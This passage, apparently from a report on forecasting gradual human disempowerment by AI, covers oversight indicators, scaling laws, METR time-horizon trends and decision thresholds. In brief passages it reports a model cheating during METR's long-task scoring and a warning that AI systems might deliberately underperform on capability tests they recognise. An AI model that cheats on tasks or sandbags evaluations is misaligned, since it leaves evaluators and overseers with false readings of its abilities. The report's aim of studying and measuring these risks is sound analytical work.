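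Many important decisions, such as whether to spend money on roads or schools, have no agreed right answer, so testers can't plant an error in them. These are the decisions in which influence matters most. Planted tests also miss anything the AI never shows a reviewer, such as an option it left out of a briefing. And they can make officials look more careful than they are, because people who know about the tests will watch for them.

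An official who catches an error may also lack the power to correct it. Testers should follow each rejected case to see whether the decision changes. If officials reject 80% of planted errors but a manager restores half of those rejected to meet a deadline, the office corrects only 40%.

### Can people still reverse a decision?

After an office adopts AI, a low number of successful appeals could mean that its decisions are good or that people have given up on appealing. An independent panel could find out which by deciding a random sample of cases again, including cases where nobody appealed. Suppose the sample indicates that 5% of the office's 100,000 decisions were wrong, and appeals had reversed only 200 of those 5,000 errors, or 4%. If appeals had reversed 40% of errors before the office adopted AI, the drop would be strong evidence that people had lost some of their power to correct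 its mistakes.

A country also needs to be able to take a whole task back from AI. A tax office could report every year how long it would take to return to human assessment, and test that estimate with a drill in one region. If the estimate rose from two weeks to eighteen months over five years, citizens could still vote for a change but would wait much longer to get it. The delay might grow because experienced staff had left or the old software no longer worked. The length of the delay is a useful early sign because it can increase while every decision is still sound and nobody is complaining.

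A long delay in returning to manual work matters when people have a realistic need to change course and no other way to do it. It doesn't always mean that people have lost influence. Few countries could quickly return to paper land records, for example, and hardly anyone minds. A forecaster should therefore also check what happens when people do object. If a government suspends a faulty system within weeks of a public outcry, the lost ability to work by hand is much less worrying.

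### Dashboards of AI influence

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects measures of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. It is explicitly about gradual disempowerment, and it lists labour, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making as roles that AI is taking over. The table gives a measure that a dashboard could plausibly use for each role.

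| Role | Possible measure | Why it could rise harmlessly | What to record beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Share of firms using AI | Staff spend less time on paperwork | Pay of new recruits, and whether strikes win anything |
| Creativity | Share of new songs and articles made with AI | More people can make what they had in mind | Who chose the subject and approved the result |
| Governance | Number of public bodies using AI | Citizens get faster answers | Share of planted errors that officials reject |
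| Companionship | Number of people who talk to an AI every day | They practise a language or plan their meals | Time they spend with other people |
| Decision-making | Share of decisions AI makes without approval | Most are trivial, such as sorting post | Time needed to return to human control |

All of these measures count use, so they would rise even if AI adoption were harmless. Use is as poor a guide to disempowerment in institutions as it is in individuals. A dashboard made up only of such counts would show growing risk even where people were losing no influence.

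Counting the firms that use AI can lead a forecaster to overestimate how much business has changed. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees in a Banque de France survey used generative AI at the start of 2026, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains. The most common obstacle to using AI more was a lack of uses for it, named by 38% of firms. In the hiring study, only about a tenth of firms were intensive users.

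Some of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose could also rise without humans losing influence. AI's share of GDP could grow because households buy AI services they like. Legislation could become more complex while AI helps ordinary citizens understand it, which might increase their influence. The share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI is a more direct measure, but somebody would have to define "major" and "mostly" and persuade companies to report it.

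Stanford's Canaries Dashboard, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues update every month, is narrower and more useful because it compares young people in jobs exposed to AI with young people in other jobs. A dashboard of human influence could also use a comparison group. For example, it could compare the share of wrong decisions that citizens get reversed at public bodies that use AI heavily with the share at similar bodies that don't. News items are best kept separate from such measures, because the number of alarming stories depends on what journalists are looking for.

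Most of the later links have no regular data yet. No country seems to publish regular figures on how many consequential decisions its government leaves to AI, how often its human reviewers catch errors, or how long it would take to return a task to people. A single ministry could start measuring all three within a year.

Human influence on culture is harder to measure, because tools for detecting AI-written text make mistakes and the companies that run recommendation systems hold most of the data on what people see. Even a perfect count of AI-made songs and articles would not show how much influence people had. A person may have directed every line of an AI-written song, and a recommendation algorithm may have kept a human-written one from reaching any listeners. Researchers could instead recruit a few thousand volunteers, record what they read, watch and listen to for a week each year, and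 trace a sample of it to find out who had the idea, who made it and how it reached the volunteers. The first few years of records would have to serve as the baseline, even though AI is already part of the culture.

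## How far the indicators depend on a theory of capability growth

Nobody yet has a theory that derives what an AI system will be able to do from the computation, data and energy that go into it, and this weakens some indicators far more than others. A forecast that AI will be able to do most of a ministry's work by 2032 can be no more reliable than the forecaster's estimate of how fast capability grows. But an official who approves errors planted by testers has stopped checking, however fast AI improves.

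A physical theory of capability growth would need a mechanism, meaning an account of why particular inputs produce particular abilities. Physical limits and scaling laws don't provide one, though people sometimes talk as if they already amounted to such a theory. Physical limits only bound how much computation is possible, and scaling laws are regularities that researchers have fitted to past training runs.

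### Physical limits and scaling laws

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. According to a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Suppose that each arithmetic operation erases 100 bits. A training run of 10^26 operations would then need at least 8 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a refrigerator uses in a week. A data-centre chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts would need about 19 million kilowatt-hours for the same run.

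Engineers could therefore improve chips by a factor of about two million before reaching the limit, so the limit rules out almost nothing that anyone expects this decade. The capacity of power stations and chip factories will restrict computation much sooner. But even if we knew exactly how much computation will be available in 2032, we would not know what anyone could do with it, because a model trained with 10^26 operations could be excellent or useless.

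Scaling laws go a step further by linking inputs to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. For training data, the usual form is

L(D) = E + A × D^(−α)

where L is the loss, D is the amount of data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Researchers estimate A and the exponent α from past runs. If α is 0.15, a hundred times as much data halves the part of the loss above E. Similar formulas hold for computation and for the size of the network. These laws are accurate enough that companies use them to plan training runs.

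A smooth fall in loss still doesn't show which tasks become possible, partly because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on working out a legal exception, an ability that matters a great deal to a benefit office. If a model's probability for the right token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%, its overall loss, on the usual logarithmic measure, would fall by only about 0.00045.

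Long tasks create another difficulty. In this simple calculation, each step fails independently and one failure ruins the task.

| Chance of failure at each step | Success on 1 step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The failure rate falls tenfold from one row to the next, but the 100-step task goes from hopeless to fairly reliable. Real systems can also detect and correct their mistakes, so a forecaster would need to know how often they do so. Scaling laws for loss leave out much of what models gain from reinforcement learning, such as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

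*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, separates how much computation will be available from what capabilities it will produce, and finds the amount easier to forecast. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product is a little over 11, which the report rounds down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute".

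How much that growth would increase capability is much less certain. With the same forecast of inputs, five more years would bring five new steps in capability if each step takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, but a 100,000-fold increase if capability grows in proportion to effective compute.

### What deep learning theory has derived

A mechanism should be easier to find for AI than for most complicated systems, because researchers choose the training equations and can record every number inside the network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They think complexity is the main obstacle to it.

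One of its successes is explaining how training stays stable. Training moves a network downhill on a surface whose height is the loss, in steps whose size depends on a setting called the learning rate, η. In a simple bowl with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηs). If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away than it started. Experimenters found that in real networks the curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near it, and theorists have since explained what keeps it there. Simon and colleagues describe work from 2025 that can closely model the whole path of training for several standard methods, at least when the network uses all its data at every step, which large models don't do.

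Theorists can also derive the order in which some simplified networks learn the parts of a task, and how to transfer certain settings from a small network to a large one. These results help engineers but are less useful to forecasters, because they describe how a network trains and not what it will be able to do afterwards.

Scaling laws themselves remain mostly unexplained. Researchers have proposed that α depends on the structure of the data, on the way networks pack many features into the same neurons, or on details of the training method. The best attempt so far to derive it is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from two properties of text:

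- The correlation between tokens that are n places apart weakens in proportion to n^(−β).
- Uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its minimum in proportion to n^(−γ).

A model that has seen P tokens can't measure correlations exactly, because chance adds noise of about P^(−1/2). It can use a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance is stronger than the noise. The furthest useful distance, n*, is where the two are equal:

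n*^(−β) = P^(−1/2), so n* = P^(1/(2β))

More data therefore lets the model make use of longer stretches of text. Putting n* into the formula for uncertainty gives

loss above the minimum ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β)

If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, a hundred times as much data would let the model use text from ten times further back, and the loss above the minimum would halve. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as about 0.33 for a collection of simple stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. Their predicted exponents closely matched those of small language models they trained on the same texts.

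This is a real derivation, but its result is narrow. It applies when data is the only bottleneck, and it assumes that the network quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks. They also had to train models to estimate γ, since nobody can count every possible context in a large body of text. Two months later, Simon and colleagues called the result progress but judged that no framework could yet robustly predict the exponents in realistic settings.

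Even a full explanation of scaling laws would account only for a model's loss, not for which tasks it can do. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of capabilities to psychology, which is furthest from their own work. They list ten open problems that they expect theorists could solve within a decade, including explaining the exponents in scaling laws. None of the ten is to derive which tasks a model will be able to do, so forecasters in the 2030s should plan to work without such a derivation.

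### An exponential or an S-curve?

Without a theory of what drives capability growth, forecasters have to choose which curve to fit to past data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) used an exponential and found that the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models instead:

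h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here h is the time horizon, K is the ceiling, r is the rate of growth and t0 is the turning point, after which growth slows. They estimated t0 as 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

The S-curve fitted much better by Ge and colleagues' measure, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting two minutes for a one-minute model counted as much as predicting two hours for a one-hour model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, which makes the second error far larger, so a handful of recent models largely determined the shape of the curve.

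Their other argument does not depend on that date. They treat capability as the product of an AI model's base ability and its ability to reason step by step, each of which takes off and then levels off. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential until the last one flattens. A long run of exponential growth might therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, with no guarantee of another. In their growth model, base ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026.

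METR replies that it has seen no slowdown, and that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In an invented example, two S-curves start at one hour and at first double every six months, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 hours and the other a ceiling of a million. After two years they reach 15.8 and 16.0 hours, a difference no existing test could detect. After ten years they reach about 1,000 and 512,000 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, wrote of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

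Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies more bluntly that the next model released after the analysis broke the predicted curve. It gives other cases where forecasters expected a trend to flatten sooner than it did, such as the growth of solar power. These are chosen examples, and the essay also describes a trend that did flatten, the airspeed record, which levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. Its better point is that understanding the process behind a trend gives better forecasts than fitting a curve. For example, someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate when an epidemic will turn, well before the turn shows up in the case numbers.

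For anyone who has no such understanding, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Counting from 2019, AI's trend was seven years old in 2026. Under one simple version of the rule, the chance that it would end within two more years was

1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 22%

But the rule's result depends on the trend's starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began in 2024, it was only two years old, and the same formula gives 1 − 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. A forecaster who doesn't know what drives the growth has no good way to choose between the starting dates.

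### What later measurements showed

The simple S-curve's forecast soon proved wrong. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which here was June 2025. METR's original time-horizon estimates for leading models on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper's data left out, at 289 minutes, though its uncertainty interval included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 was then measured at about 12 hours.

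Part of that jump occurred because METR (2026) had revised its tasks in January, which alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours, close to the bottom of the 5-to-66-hour interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The new model's result is still strong evidence against the curve, but the curve's error is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers.

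The two-part model of Ge and colleagues should be judged separately because its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026. Newsroom America reported that METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities in November, which is evidence against a mid-2026 plateau in work that a computer can check. It is weaker evidence against the general idea of staggered breakthroughs, which can fit almost any result if its supporters can always say that a new breakthrough restarted growth. To make the idea testable, they would have to define a breakthrough in advance.

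Newer measurements of the time horizon have done little to settle the exact shape of its growth. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The first figure is close to the 12 hours from February and would suggest that growth has paused, while the second would suggest that it has sped up dramatically.

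Forecasters who agree that the time horizon is growing exponentially still get very different dates if they use different doubling times. The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, if it grew from 12 hours in February 2026 at the doubling times METR published with its revised tasks.

| Period used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
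| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| The S-curve with its turning point in June 2025 | Does not apply | Never |

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

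Even a partial explanation of why capabilities grow would help forecasters. The online post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth sped up because companies began spending more on reinforcement learning, and that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of their computation. While the share is small, companies can raise it much faster than their total budgets, but not indefinitely. This gives forecasters something to check besides the growth curve. If companies published the share, forecasters could see whether growth stayed fast long after the share stopped rising, in which case the explanation would be wrong.

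### Why a mechanism makes an early sign more trustworthy

Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem. Their computer simulations share the same basic physics but give different estimates of how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause. To narrow the range, researchers look for emergent constraints, which are relationships across many simulations between something observable today and a later outcome. If simulations with more of the first also have more of the second, measuring the first in the real world helps researchers judge which simulations to believe.

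In 2006, Alex Hall and Xin Qu found a good indicator of how much melting snow will add to climate warming. When snow melts in spring, it uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. Simulations in which this effect is strong every spring also show a strong effect over a century of climate change, and satellites can measure the spring effect now. The relation held up in later generations of simulations because the same process operates over weeks in spring and over decades as the climate warms.

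Many other constraints have done worse. In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues took eleven published constraints on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and tested them on a newer generation of simulations. Nearly all of them became weaker, many of them much weaker, and the ranges they gave for climate sensitivity were on average about 50% wider. The newer simulations represent clouds differently, which probably explains much of the change, but some of the relations may have been coincidences. Several had come with a plausible physical explanation, so such an explanation is not enough. Researchers also have to test the mechanism itself and then try the relation on simulations that weren't used to find it.

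A seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can complete described models from 2019 to early 2025 well, but growth since 2024, when reasoning models arrived, has been much faster. The trend changed with the new generation of models, and nobody had an explanation of it from which they could have predicted the change.

Forecasters of slow harms have no set of simulated societies to compare, but they can use the method that worked for snow and look for a small, fast version of the process they fear. For example, officials in one office might stop checking an AI system because their checks rarely find anything, and a ministry might later close its review teams for the same reason. If the process is the same in both cases, a trial in a few dozen offices can help predict what happens in the ministry. The trial would mislead if the ministry lost control by another route, for the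 same reason that a surrogate can fail the Prentice condition.

### Which indicators need a growth theory

A forecaster can judge how far an indicator depends on a theory of capability growth by comparing how much its reading would change a forecast if growth were fast and if it were slow. Suppose officials used to reject 80% of planted errors and now reject 20%. A forecaster might judge this four times as probable under drift (a lasting loss of citizens' influence) as under correction if growth is fast, and three times as probable if it is slow. Starting from 10%, the probability of drift would rise to 31% with fast growth and 25% with slow growth. The same forecaster might give AI a 90% chance of being able to do most government work by 2035 if growth is fast, and a 20% chance if it is slow. The assumption about growth changes the first forecast by 6 points and the second by 70. These numbers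 are invented, but this is the kind of difference to expect.

| Indicator | Need for a growth theory | What else it needs | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date when AI will be able to do a job | High, especially for distant dates | Tests that resemble the job | Growth speeds up or stalls |
| A precursor, such as falling revenue from wage taxes | Low for whether the next step follows, higher for when | A reliable order of events | Steps come together or in another order |
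| Present influence, such as the share of planted errors that officials reject | None for the reading itself | A causal account of institutions | People keep or lose influence by another route |

Of the indicators, extrapolations to specific dates depend most on a theory of capability growth, and they depend on it more the further ahead they look. METR's exponential and the two-part model of Ge and colleagues gave similar forecasts for about five months, then diverged completely. A ministry can use a fitted trend to decide which software to buy next spring, and can check it against new AI models, but the same trend is almost no help in deciding whether to train tax inspectors who will work until 2060.

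To use a precursor, a forecaster mainly needs to know what tends to follow it. A doctor who sees an early symptom can often predict the next one without knowing when it will appear. If a government stops listening to workers once it no longer needs their taxes, a fall in wage-tax revenue is a warning however fast AI capabilities grow.

But the order of these steps is uncertain. A government could let AI decide benefit claims, school places and parole while still collecting plenty of tax from wages, and a forecaster waiting for revenue to fall would get no warning. Fast growth makes this more likely, because steps that would otherwise be years apart could overlap. Watching each step separately is safer than relying on an early one to warn of the rest.

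Measures of citizens' present influence do not require a theory of capability growth, but they raise a harder political question about which routes of influence matter most. If officials reject almost no planted errors, but courts suspend faulty systems within weeks and ministers lose their jobs over wrongful decisions, citizens may still have a good deal of influence. In another country, officials might check every case carefully but have no power to change the policy. Even a complete theory of deep learning would not answer that question, so forecasters would learn more by comparing countries with different courts and different oversight of officials.

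### If capability stopped growing tomorrow

Some slow harms might arise from the spread of today's AI, even if its capabilities stop growing. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility "Cognitive Industrialization", in which work that only today's best systems can do becomes cheap and widely available. Their examples of what those systems have already done include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux and drafting patches for them.

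They estimate that the cost of computation for a fixed piece of AI work falls by at least three-quarters every year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The prices companies charge for a fixed level of performance have recently fallen even faster.

Adoption could still grow a lot, since few of the French firms in the Banque de France's hiring study used AI intensively. If the rest slowly caught up, they could hire fewer juniors and check fewer decisions for many years, even if AI models stopped improving.

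The claim is weaker than it looks, because those falling costs come partly from better algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving along with the abilities of the best models, hardware improvements of 1.5 times a year would reduce the cost of the $1 billion job only to about $17 million after ten years. So the argument assumes that the most capable models stop improving but engineers keep making them cheaper. That is plausible, but it is still a forecast about technical progress.

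A permanent ceiling on capability would also limit how far the harm could go. Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on AI that can do almost any cognitive work, which leaves people nothing to bargain with. If AI could only ever do half the tasks in a ministry, officials could lose a lot of influence over those tasks, but the government would still need people for the other half, and they could refuse to work. Adoption could therefore cause a serious loss of influence without further growth in capability, but a nearly complete loss would probably require more capable AI. Some of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration expected a long tail of tasks that only people could do, and they would be right if there were such a ceiling.

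The opposite worry is that faster growth would shorten every warning. Suppose a forecaster first notices a ministry's reliance on AI when AI decides 10% of its cases, and the ministry can no longer go back to human decisions once the share reaches 60%. If the share grows by 5 percentage points a year, the warning lasts ten years. At 25 points a year it lasts two, which is too short if setting up an independent appeals body takes three. The observation would be equally good evidence in both cases, but in the second it would come too late to help much.

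Capability growth doesn't set the pace of every step towards a slow-onset harm. Suppose AI will take two years to become good enough for a ministry to use, the ministry will then take four years to change the law and buy a system, and its experienced staff will take four more to leave. If capability grew four times as fast, the total would fall only from ten years to eight and a half. The warning time would shrink much more if very capable AI also helped to draft the laws and install the systems, as some experts expect.

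A forecaster can check directly whether warnings are getting shorter, without knowing why capability is growing. For example, tax offices that began trials in 2024 might take four years to let AI decide cases, while offices that begin in 2028 take one.

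## Updating, acting on and scoring a forecast before the outcome arrives

A forecaster who watches several steps towards a slow harm has to combine the readings into one probability, decide what action it justifies, and find a way to check how good the forecasts are years before anyone can observe the outcome. The easiest mistake in combining the readings is to count one cause several times.

### Three signs or one

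Suppose a forecaster gives drift (a lasting loss of citizens' influence over their government) a probability of 10%. Over the next year, benefit officials overrule their AI system less often, spend less time on each case, and rewrite fewer of its guidelines. The forecaster judges each change twice as probable under drift as under correction. If the three signs are independent, so that under either hypothesis one of them doesn't make the others more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply:

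odds on drift = 1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/9, a probability of about 47%

But a single budget cut could have produced all three, by leaving fewer officials with more cases each. The three signs then carry no more information than one:

odds on drift = 1/9 × 2 = 2/9, a probability of about 18%

Most real cases fall in between, and for these the forecaster can estimate how probable each sign is given the signs already seen. Once officials have started overruling the system less, shorter case times might be 90% probable under drift and 75% under correction, a ratio of only 1.2. Given both of those signs, fewer rewritten guidelines might be 95% probable under drift and 90% under correction, a ratio of 1.06. The combined ratio is 2 × 1.2 × 1.06, or about 2.5, and the probability of drift is 22%.

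It helps to group indicators by the causes they might share before the data arrive, then look for evidence that a shared cause would not produce. For example, if officials miss more planted errors after a budget cut reduces staff, the cut could explain the decline, but it wouldn't explain the same decline in an office that kept all its staff. One reading from that office is therefore more informative than several additional readings from offices that lost staff. Expert opinions should also be grouped by shared causes, since ten experts who have all read the same METR chart may add little to what one of them would have said.

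### How early is early enough

The lead time of an indicator is the interval between its appearance and the last moment at which a response would still work. The indicator is useful for prevention only if

lead time > time to measure + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a government measures officials' independence with an annual survey, and the results take six months to publish. Ministers then need nine months to decide, and setting up an independent appeals body takes two years. In the worst case this adds up to 51 months, so a warning sign that appears four years before the outcome comes too late. Measuring the same indicator monthly and publishing the figures within a month would cut the total to 35 months, leaving 13 to spare.

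Delay costs more when the thing measured grows exponentially. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimate, a year's delay means growth of

2^(12/4) = 8 times

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a regulator who needs a year to prepare for AI that can do 96-hour tasks has to start when AI can do 12-hour tasks. With METR's older doubling time of seven months, the regulator could wait until AI can do 29-hour tasks. A regulator who doesn't know which rate will hold should plan for the faster one if being late would be much worse than being early.

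Evaluators may also fall behind because they can't afford the hardest tests. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates tests of AI systems every three months from 2025 to 2030. In the simulation, a thorough evaluation includes tasks from those a system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. A task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. When money is short, evaluators drop the longest tasks first.

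Bova compared two ways of detecting that AI had reached a time horizon of about 290 hours. METR's method, which fits a curve to successes and failures, detected the milestone promptly even on a small budget. A more conventional score that gives extra weight to harder tasks detected it late on a reduced budget, and smaller budgets made the score more likely to miss the milestone altogether.

In an invented example, an evaluator has seven tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours and are worth 1 to 7 points, in that order. The alarm goes off at 22 of the 28 points. Half the budget pays for every task except the longest, so even a perfect system would score only 21 and couldn't set off the alarm. Someone who fits a curve to the results from the other six tasks might still predict the danger.

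Bova's simulation was an easy test of METR's method, though, because the simulated systems succeed and fail according to exactly the kind of curve that the method fits. The simulation also fixes the slope of that curve, whereas the slopes for real systems vary a good deal. Fithian's finding that longer tasks are not always harder is another reason for doubt. Bova's model is good evidence that tight budgets can delay a warning, but weaker evidence that curve-fitting solves the problem.

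Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a more basic objection in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. AI companies' safety plans tend to assume that some milder ability will appear well before a dangerous one, but the gap could be shorter than the interval between evaluations, or one improvement could produce both abilities at once. If evaluations happen every six months and the gap lasts four, an evaluation will fall inside it only two times in three. A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it lacks the ability. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software vulnerabilities in its first tests, and 71% on a single attempt after other researchers gave it better tools.

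Precursors in institutions can also arrive together. A ministry might sign one contract under which an AI system takes over advice, decisions and the first stage of appeals on the same day. But the contract has a start date, and often a public tender months earlier. A forecaster who reads tenders could get a warning that measuring officials' behaviour would not provide.

### Statistical warnings of a tipping point

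Some systems have a tipping point, beyond which a small further change moves them into a different state that is hard to leave. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for statistical signs that one is near. The main sign is slower recovery from disturbances, like a ball that takes longer to roll back to the middle as its bowl gets shallower. In the simplest model,

next deviation = φ × present deviation + new shock

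where φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. As φ approaches 1, disturbances last longer and pile up, so the variance (a measure of how widely the readings swing) rises. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the variance of the readings is 1/(1 − φ²).

| φ | Steps until half a disturbance has gone | Variance of the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 25 |

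These warning signs can work in nature. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and compared it with an unaltered lake nearby. The signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

Computer outages could be a similar test of reliance on AI. Suppose a benefit office's AI system fails for a day several times a year. At first, staff clear each backlog in two days, but three years later they need ten. The office may be losing its ability to cope without the system, even though its performance on normal days looks unchanged.

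These statistics need a lot of data. A researcher needs about 200 readings from each of two periods to tell a φ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with reasonable confidence. Collecting that many would take under two years with daily backlog figures but about 400 years with annual national statistics.

False alarms are also common. Variance rises when shocks get bigger, as in a pandemic, and recovery slows when an office is short of staff for ordinary reasons. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that researchers who study only systems that collapsed tend to find warning signs even where the collapse happened by chance. False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when few systems are near a tipping point. If 5 of 100 ministries are near one, and a test detects 4 of them but also flags 10% of the rest, about 10 of its 14 alarms will be false.

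A big enough shock can also tip a system that showed no sign of slowing. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen argued in 2010 that the abrupt warmings during the last ice age happened this way. And a slow-onset harm may have no tipping point. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on a steady decline in human influence, which these statistics could miss entirely.

### When a probability justifies action

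Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a warning is worth acting on. Let p be the probability of the harm, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid if the harm were on its way. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, so it makes sense to act when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

L is only the part of the loss that the action would prevent. If the total loss is 1,000 and an appeals body would prevent half of it, L is 500. The invented figures below treat each action separately.

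| Action | Cost | Loss avoided under drift | Act if the probability of drift exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of planted-error tests | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Keep a reserve of officials trained to work without AI | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Forbid AI to decide claims alone | 240 | 600 | 40% |

If one budget cut explained all three signs in the earlier example, the probability was 18%, high enough to justify the first two actions but not the ban. A forecaster who counted the signs separately would have reached 47% and recommended the ban. The mistake matters here only because the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold for the ban. Both would lead to the same decision about publishing test results.

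The rule assumes a choice between acting now and never acting. Waiting may be best if a government can wait six months for better evidence and still respond in time, but it can no longer do so once the lead time has nearly run out.

A bigger difficulty is that L can take almost any value. If a forecaster values a permanent loss of human influence highly enough, C/L shrinks towards zero and the rule recommends any precaution. Sarma and colleagues make this objection to the common argument that being unprepared for AGI would do more harm than preparing too early. They add that the harms of precaution are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that regulation prevented. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow might also concentrate power in a few AI laboratories, which is one of the slow-onset risks the precaution is supposed to prevent.

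### Fixed thresholds or reassessment

Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires", in which a government commits in advance to respond when an indicator crosses a fixed level. They argue that people find it hard to choose the right level beforehand, will dispute what a crossing means, and can't foresee which response the circumstances will call for. They prefer concrete triggers for reassessment that leave the response open, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself.

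Anthropic's decision to lower its recommended computation threshold supports them, because it shows how quickly a fixed level can go out of date. Their own evidence, that past AI milestones did not change policy dramatically, is less convincing. Governments had mostly not promised to act when AI passed a professional exam, so their inaction is weak evidence of how well a promise would have worked.

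Reassessment also uses up lead time and gives everyone who would lose from a response a chance to argue that this threshold crossing doesn't count. A fixed commitment is valuable because people make it before they know whom it will hurt.

It makes sense to make cheap, reversible steps automatic and to send expensive ones to review. For example, if officials reject fewer than half of planted errors for two quarters in a row, an independent panel could start rechecking a sample of the office's decisions without anyone's permission. A more expensive step, such as banning AI from deciding claims, could go to a review with a 60-day deadline. Each threshold could also expire after two years unless someone renews it, which would force a regular check on whether it is out of date.

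Requiring two bad quarters in a row reduces false alarms but delays the alarm by three months. If chance alone produces a bad quarter 10% of the time, it produces two in a row only about 1% of the time, assuming the quarters are independent.

Only some responses can wait until effects are visible. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, and adjust labour policy as jobs and wages change. Governments would still have to prepare retraining programmes and unemployment insurance years ahead, because these take that long to legislate and build.

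### What happens once people know the indicator

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the released model. Gaming can also lower a score. Barnett and Thiergart warn that an AI system might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities if it recognised the test.

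A ministry that has to publish its planted-error results could teach officials to spot the planted cases. Auditors can make this harder by publishing the method and the results but keeping the cases secret and changing them often. They can also use a second measure that the ministry doesn't expect. Suppose the share of planted errors that officials reject rises from 60% to 85%, while an independent panel finds that officials still correct only 60% of the mistakes in real cases. Coaching would then be a more likely explanation for the rise than better judgement. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the auditors, but the auditors could release each year's cases after retiring them.

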